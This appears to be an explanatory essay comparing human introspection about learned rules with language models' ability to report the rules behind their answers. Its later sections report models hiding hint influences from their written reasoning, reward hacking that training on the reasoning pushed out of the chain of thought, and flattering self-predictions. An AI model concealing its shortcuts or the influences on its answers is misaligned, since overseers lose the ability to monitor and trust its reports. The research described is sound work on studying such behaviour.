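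An artificial grammar works like a map with one-way paths. Each path adds a letter, and every route from start to finish produces an acceptable string. This grammar allows both of the strings above:

| Place on the map | Possible next letters |
|---|---|
| Start | T (go to 1) or V (go to 3) |
| 1 | P (stay at 1) or T (go to 2) |
| 2 | X (go to 3) or S (finish) |
| 3 | X (stay at 3) or V (go to 4) |
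| 4 | P (go to 2) or S (finish) |

In VXVS, the first V leads to place 3, the X stays there, the next V leads to place 4, and the S finishes the string. VXXXS breaks the rules because its S comes at place 3, and a string cannot finish from there.

Hardly anyone could reconstruct this table after memorising some strings, but people can beat chance without it. Under this grammar, for instance, the final S always comes after T, P or V, so someone who has noticed that no string ends in XS can reject VXXXS without knowing anything else.

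Dulany, Carlson and Dewey tested this kind of explanation in 1984. Dulany had already argued, in the dispute over Verplanck's trading cards, that people sort by rules they can state. In the new study, people judged each string and marked the letters that made it acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers treated each mark as a partial rule, such as "VS at the end is good", and calculated how often it would give the right answer for strings with that feature. These rules predicted people's accuracy, with no significant amount left for unconscious knowledge to explain.

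To see how a partial rule can work, suppose that a learner, Nadia, has noticed only that many of the strings she memorised ended in VS. She accepts new strings if they end that way and rejects the rest:

| String | Follows the grammar? | Nadia's answer | Is she right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VXVS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TPTXVS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TTXVS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VVPS | Yes | No | No |
| VXXXS | No | No | Yes |
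| TPTPS | No | No | Yes |
| VPXS | No | No | Yes |
| TXXVS | No | Yes | No |

Nadia gets six out of eight right, or 75 percent, without knowing the grammar.

Still, the marks don't prove that people judged the strings by these rules. Somebody might feel that a string is wrong, then look for a suspicious part and mark it. Whatever knowledge produced the feeling could also guide the search, so the marks would predict accuracy even if the person had no rule beforehand. The scoring may also raise the predicted accuracy, because it tests a rule only on strings that have the marked feature. Predicted accuracy also rose when Hislop scored his students' rules in a similar way.

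People may also judge without any rule, by comparing a new string with the ones they memorised. Someone who says "it looked like one I'd learned" could then be describing their method completely and accurately, but an experimenter who expects a rule would record the answer as a failure to explain.

Research on amnesia makes it harder to attribute all of people's success at judging strings to fragments they can recall. Knowlton and Squire (1996) found that people with amnesia judged strings as well as other people did, but couldn't recall the groups of letters that the others remembered. People with and without amnesia could also judge strings that followed the same grammar with different letters, though less well. Nadia's rule about VS wouldn't help with the new letters, but a rule about repetition, such as "the first two letters can be the same", would still work, so even this result doesn't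 require knowledge of the whole grammar.

### Asking about the knowledge a person used

In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two criteria for deciding whether somebody has learned something without being aware of it. The *information criterion* is that the experimenter must ask about the knowledge that produced the person's performance. The *sensitivity criterion* is that the question must detect that knowledge as well as the performance test does. After reviewing the research, they concluded that nobody had convincingly demonstrated unconscious learning.

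Suppose an experimenter asks Nadia what the rules of the grammar were. She says she has no idea, so the experimenter records her as unaware. Since she judged 75 percent of the strings correctly, she seems to have learned unconsciously.

The question fails the information criterion because it asks about the grammar, which Nadia never used. A question about how the strings ended would have been relevant. The experimenter could have found out from her mistakes that she was judging strings by whether they ended in VS. She rejected VVPS, which follows the grammar but doesn't end in VS, and accepted TXXVS, which ends in VS but breaks the grammar. Testing her on more strings like these would help distinguish her rule from other partial rules.

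The interview also fails the sensitivity criterion. In the test, Nadia saw each string and only had to answer yes or no, so even a slight suspicion about VS could improve her score. In the interview, she had to recall the pattern unaided and be confident enough to mention it. A fairer test would show her the endings VS, TS, PS and XS many times, in new strings, and ask each time how common that ending had been and how sure she was. If her answers were no better than chance but she still judged strings by their endings, the case for learning without awareness would be much more convincing.

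But a more sensitive question can lead the experimenter to mistake an unconscious influence for awareness. Nadia might say that VS was a common ending just because it feels right to her, without remembering any string that ended that way. Asking how sure she is only partly helps, since people can be confident in a feeling they can't explain. The two criteria are therefore better at exposing weak claims of unconscious learning than at proving that a person was aware.

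The experiment in which Hislop's students made up their own rules meets these standards better. The students could name any cue, and because they answered after every card, forgetting is a less likely explanation. But they still had to put a cue into words to report it, whereas they could press the right button with only a vague impression.

### A new verb without a meaning

A recent language experiment shows how much can depend on what researchers ask. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people a made-up verb, "blork". Participants dragged nouns into gaps in sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___" and learned whether they had chosen the right gap. The correct subjects were white things, such as eggs and sheep, and the correct objects were red things, such as tomatoes and lobsters. The researchers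 know of no English verb that works like this.

Once people had placed at least 90 percent of the nouns correctly in a block of 12, they went on to 80 new items without feedback. Half of these were passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", in which the nouns have to change places. The 40 people in the analysis had never seen the verb in the passive, but they were not reliably less accurate on these sentences.

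Wilson and Frank then asked people what they thought the verb meant. Only five of the 40 suggested a meaning, such as "changed" or "ruined", and those five handled the passive no better than the others. Some of the others stated the rule correctly, so people who didn't suggest a meaning were not always unable to explain the word. One wrote that "white things blork red things" and added that they couldn't think of a word with a similar meaning.

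Anyone who knows that rule and has an ordinary knowledge of English can do the task. A question about meaning would therefore fail the information criterion if a researcher used it to test whether people knew the rule. Wilson and Frank used their question to check whether people relied on the meaning of a familiar verb, and it was suitable for that purpose. They counted blank and unclear answers as no meaning, but their results were the same when they left those answers out.

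We can't tell from the quoted answers how many of the 40 could have stated the rule about colours. The share may be higher than among people in general, because Wilson and Frank left out 14 people who never reached 90 percent in training. All 40 also used their knowledge of how to turn an active English sentence into a passive one, which many fluent speakers would struggle to describe, but nobody asked them about it.

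### Measuring how well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson did find some accurate reports in earlier research. For example, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say to some extent how they weighed different kinds of information. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since these professionals may have been repeating what their teachers had told them to consider. To show more insight than that, a person would have to give a more accurate account of their own judgments than an observer could.

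Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. In another study, people chose between films and later had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen.

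To find the weights people had actually used, the researchers fitted several models to each person's choices. In the standard model, a person gives every option a score and picks the higher one:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>9</sub>*a*<sub>9</sub>

Here *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>9</sub> are the option's attributes, and *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>9</sub> are the weights. The other models allow for shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute. The standard model was the best fit for only 40 percent of people. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, which could have made accurate reports look wrong.

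For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the reported weights and the fitted ones. These are the averages:

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to name it to get a nearly perfect score. People reported their method less accurately than their weights. Morris and colleagues report that people who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as people who hadn't.

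The observers saw all the choices another person had made and earned money for describing that person's weights and method accurately. They did worse than the people who had made the choices. This is stronger evidence than the Nisbett and Bellows experiment could provide, because its observers had only a brief description to go on. People were also more accurate about themselves than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

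Nisbett and Wilson could still accept much of this. They expect people to be accurate when the reasons for a choice are sensible ones, and all nine attributes were sensible reasons for choosing a home. They also agree that people know their own long-standing likes and dislikes. Someone who has always hated traffic can report giving it a large weight without having observed how they chose, but the observers didn't know about such preferences. The results are therefore good evidence that people know things about their choices that others can't easily infer, but weaker evidence that people can observe how they choose.

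Accuracy may also vary with the kind of choice. In a college thesis on food, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9 percent gave a ranking whose top matched the top of the ranking implied by their choices. But 27 choices are few for inferring how someone ranks nine attributes, and errors in that inference would make people's self-knowledge look worse than it is.

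People choosing a home also have an easier report to make than people learning a concept. They can apply the same preferences to every choice, and the researchers can give them a list of everything that might have mattered. A learner may go through several hypotheses in 100 trials and may use cues the experimenter never thought of. A single set of weights reported at the end could describe a home-buyer's choices well, but a learner's could be wrong about most of the choices they made.

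## Whether language models can report the rules behind their answers

Researchers use experiments to find out whether a language model's stated rule is a *faithful explanation*, meaning one that correctly names what produced the answer. They can erase the model's memory of a question and ask it again with one word changed, as often as they like, which a psychologist can't do with a human participant. They can also train a model on a rule of their choosing and then ask about the rule when none of the examples are in view.

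### Rules learned from examples in the prompt

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models a task much like sorting cards. The items were strings of five words or digits, such as "pig dog 4 cat lizard". Each was labelled true or false according to a simple hidden rule, such as "contains a digit" or "starts with the word 'lizard'". After seeing 64 labelled strings, the model had to label a new one. In separate tests, it saw labelled strings of the same kind and had to pick the rule from two options or state it in its own words.

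Ordinary strings can fit several rules. If the hidden rule is "contains the word 'dog'", only a string containing "DOG" can show whether capitals matter. Half of the examples therefore contained such alterations, and some tests used a kind of alteration missing from the examples.

Sherburn and colleagues scored each model on the three rules it applied best. The table compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023:

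| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ordinary strings correctly | 99% | 100% |
| Labelled altered strings correctly | 90% | 93% |
| Picked the right rule from two | 45% | 100% |
| Stated the rule in its own words | 7% | 72% |

GPT-3 labelled the strings almost as well as GPT-4 but did no better than chance at picking the rule. GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, so part of the gap may reflect how well each model answers questions in general. The researchers doubt this explains all of it. They fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled more than 90 percent of strings correctly for each of ten kinds of rule, but it then stated none of 200 rules correctly. Next, they trained it on correct statements of nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. For seven of the ten, it still never stated the rule, although nine kinds may be too few to teach a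 general skill.

A correct statement is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. First, labels can't fully identify the rule behind them. A model that uses the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" will give the same labels as one that checks only for "lizard", unless somebody tests the made-up word. Second, the examples were still in the prompt, so GPT-4 may have worked out the rule only when asked, as Mara did. Sherburn and colleagues suggest looking for the difference inside the model. If the same internal activity contributed to both the label and the statement, that would be evidence of a faithful explanation.

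### Rules learned through fine-tuning

A model can't infer a rule by rereading examples it no longer has access to. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about places with names such as "City 50337". One statement gave that city's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no training example said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the unidentified one, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

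When the researchers asked which city the name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time, averaged over Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. It also often picked out a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

In another experiment, the model learned 19 simple functions, each with a random name such as "rkadzu". Each basic training example gave one input and its output, such as 19 and 6. That pair fits both "divide by 3 and round down" and "subtract 13", so the model had to combine several examples to identify the function. Afterwards, the researchers asked it to write a definition of each function.

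A model might give a popular answer such as "x + 14" whichever function it is asked about. To allow for this, Treutlein and colleagues also asked about the other functions' names and counted how often the model gave "x + 14" for them. If it gives that definition 40 percent of the time for the function that adds 14 and equally often for the others, its 40 percent success rate reflects a habit, and it has learned nothing about which name goes with which function. A model that ignores the name but always gives one of the 19 definitions will average 1/19, or about 5 percent, on this shuffled-name baseline.

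The fine-tuned model beat the baseline and could define most of the functions. It had trouble with the more complicated affine functions, which multiply the input by one number and add another. Large numbers alone didn't cause the trouble, since in a further experiment it learned functions such as "x + 883".

The model gave all these answers without writing out any reasoning first, but it might still have recalled some training examples and worked out the rule silently when asked. To check, the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked it the same questions. The ordinary model did worse than the fine-tuned one and essentially failed on the cities, so the fine-tuned model had probably identified the cities and functions during training.

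Even so, the definition a model gives for a function may not be what it uses to compute outputs. The inputs ran only from −99 to 98, and training covered each combination of function and input about 13 times, so GPT-3.5 could have memorised the outputs and used the definition only to answer questions about it.

A model can produce the right outputs without reliably reporting the rules behind them. In a version without function names, each example gave the model inputs and outputs from one of two functions, but it wasn't told that there were two. It learned to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the right pair of functions from a list, it did better than the baseline but still poorly.

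### Models that describe their own habits

In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues used training examples to teach language models particular ways of behaving, but did not train them to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to make risky choices answered "risk-seeking" when asked how they choose between two lotteries. Another model, trained on computer code with security flaws, could state that its code was insecure, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

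Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with smaller, openly available models. They also repeated an experiment with a game in which a model tries to make somebody say a particular word without saying it first. With a very small adjustment to one layer of the network, the models described themselves correctly in 100 percent of answers about risk and 85 percent of answers about insecure code. In the word game, they did so in 66 percent of answers when the secret word was "ring" and 56 percent when it was "spring".

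Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of this by adding one fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. One possible explanation is that the model can detect its own tendencies, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests. Another is that the vector pushes the model towards risk in everything it writes, including its answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" In that case, the answer is true and has the same cause as the choices, but the model hasn't detected anything about itself.

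The vectors didn't give a model a general ability to describe itself. Vectors for risk-taking produced correct descriptions of insecure code only about 20 percent of the time, and vectors for insecure code produced correct descriptions of risk-taking about 10 percent of the time.

A constant tendency to take risks is also much simpler than a rule such as "red figures go on the left", which requires different behaviour in different cases. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that models describe a trained behaviour less well when it appears only in response to a trigger. Models' success in reporting general habits is therefore weak evidence that they can report conditional rules.

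### People and models learning the same ranking

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. Both learned from true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein". These statements always named each pair in the same order, but the test covered every pair in both orders.

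Three fine-tuned models, each with about 70 billion weights, got all the training statements right but performed at chance when the two names swapped places. Human participants answered between 86 and 90 percent of all test statements correctly. These figures exclude 18 of the 72 participants, who hadn't learned the training statements well enough.

After the test, participants wrote down the ranking and said how far they had kept it in mind. The 37 who said they had relied on it heavily were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the other 17. Response times, recorded before anyone asked, support these reports, which might otherwise be doubted because someone who had just written out the ranking with ease might assume they had been using it all along. People who said they hadn't relied on the ranking took longer over swapped names and over pairs that weren't neighbours, as they would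 if they had to piece together separate statements. Those who said they had relied on it took about the same time over everything.

One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put the finished ranking in its prompt. It could use a ranking in its prompt to answer, but fine-tuning on the statements hadn't given it one that it could use the same way.

This seems to conflict with the results for functions, because GPT-3.5 could also find a function's input from its output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could already invert simple functions before fine-tuning. It had also learned about Paris and "x + 14" by then, whereas the chess ranking was new. Fine-tuned models may be better at recognising a rule they have already learned than at constructing a new one.

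### Testing an explanation by changing the input

If a stated rule is correct, it predicts which changes to the input will change the answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used this as a test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*. In one example, Llama 2 answers that a job applicant isn't suitable for a software post. The researchers ask for a small edit to the résumé that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaces a biology degree with a computer science degree. They then give it the edited résumé in a new conversation that doesn't include their earlier request. The explanation passes if the model now answers yes.

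Results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits meant to change the model's answer worked for film reviews but not for the other three tasks. Passing this test doesn't require much self-knowledge, since anyone could guess that replacing "excellent" with "terrible" would change how a model classifies a review.

Researchers can make guessing harder by planting an influence that a model would not normally give as a reason. The usual procedure is:

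1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to C, check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

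Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 70 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
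| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models may mention some influences more often than others. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

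Young reports higher rates of acknowledging hints than Chen and colleagues do. DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both studies, acknowledged hints 75 percent of the time in Young's study and 39 percent in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so the higher figures don't show that models have become more candid.

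The measured rate depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. For the table, another AI model judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. Young's second method counted any passage with telltale phrases as an acknowledgment and used other AI judges only for the rest, which put the rate for the professor hint at 97 percent instead of 54. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to C, the second method would count that as an acknowledgment, but the first might not.

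Some of the apparent failures to mention a hint may not be failures, because models sometimes change their answers when asked again, and a few of these changes will match the hint by chance. Young asked each model each question once with each hint, for a total of 5,976 answers per hint. If 3 percent of those answers would have changed to the suggested option anyway, that would account for about 180 of the 650 changes under the hint about an earlier answer. In those cases, the model would be right not to mention the hint. Asking each question several times without a hint would show how common such changes are.

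A passing score also has a limited meaning, because an explanation that mentions the professor may be wrong about everything else. An explanation that omits the professor resembles the rules given by Hislop's students, which left out a cue the students had used.

The results also depend on whether researchers examine a model's reasoning or its final answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning referred to the hint, but only 28.6 percent of their final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning and never in its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but many models may have left out the hint because the prompt asked them to select one answer, not to give reasons. For ConceptARC, researchers did ask for a rule, but they collected it from the final answer, so those rules may also omit parts of the models' reasoning.

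### When training changes the report

Verplanck found that when an experimenter praised students for the rules they stated, those rules stopped matching the choices they were supposed to guide. Similarly, a language model's account of its reasoning can stop matching how it reaches its answers if training rewards or penalises what it writes about that reasoning.

Google described such a case in October 2026. During training, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

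| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the beginning and their number grew by 26 percent, as the signs of them did. The number the model didn't mention would then have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged only by what the model wrote would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

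In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though it comes from one pair of runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

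Models may not report honestly even when training doesn't directly reward or penalize their reasoning. Young describes another experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which training that rewarded only the outcome taught models to exploit hints. The models mentioned exploiting them less than 2 percent of the time.

Rewarding a model for good explanations, like penalising it for bad ones, may teach it to work out what the experimenter wants to hear, even when its own answers come from something else. Sherburn and colleagues reduced this risk by first checking that GPT-3's labels closely followed the rules they were training it to state. Nobody can make that check for most tasks outside the laboratory, because the model's actual rule is unknown.

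### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The best evidence for accurate self-reports comes from experiments in which models can't guess the answer from common sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. A model might learn to weight one attribute heavily and another hardly at all. The models could then report their weights accurately without seeing any of their choices, and further training improved the reports.

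These weights were random and new, unlike the long-standing preferences that people may have reported to Morris and colleagues, so general knowledge or a plausible guess would not have produced accurate reports of them. The reports therefore meet Nisbett and Wilson's demand that a report be more accurate than an onlooker's guess. But they don't show that the models observed themselves deciding, since training could have given them both a way of choosing and a separate ability to state the weights.

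According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. The paper itself belongs to a related line of research, in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. The concept doesn't appear in the text of the conversation, so a model that names it can't have got it by reading. But a model that notices an inserted concept may still be unable to explain how it arrived at an ordinary answer.

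Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much less self-knowledge when they asked models about everyday behaviour. They measured how often models did things such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and compared this with the models' own predictions. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0 percent of the time in every school and university subject tested, but its actual rate varied by subject.

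Across nine sets of tests, models' predictions from a general description had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Blandfort and Pawar then used the same questions to ask about somebody else:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
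| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself matched its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general. Its answers about itself also matched other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Similarly, in an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, readers explained their judgments much as observers would have. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text how AI assistants tend to behave, and that they describe themselves accordingly.

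Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The researchers couldn't fully determine whether the models didn't know how they would behave or knew and misreported it.

These results don't directly contradict the more favourable ones. Binder and colleagues asked models about their response to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how often something would happen across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model's response to one prompt depends on the internal activity that prompt sets off, so training might teach the model to report something about that activity. No single pass through the network contains a rate across many situations. Asking a model for the rule it has just used to solve a puzzle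 may be closer to asking about its response to one prompt, but neither study did this.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their improved predictions partly matched how they had behaved before training.
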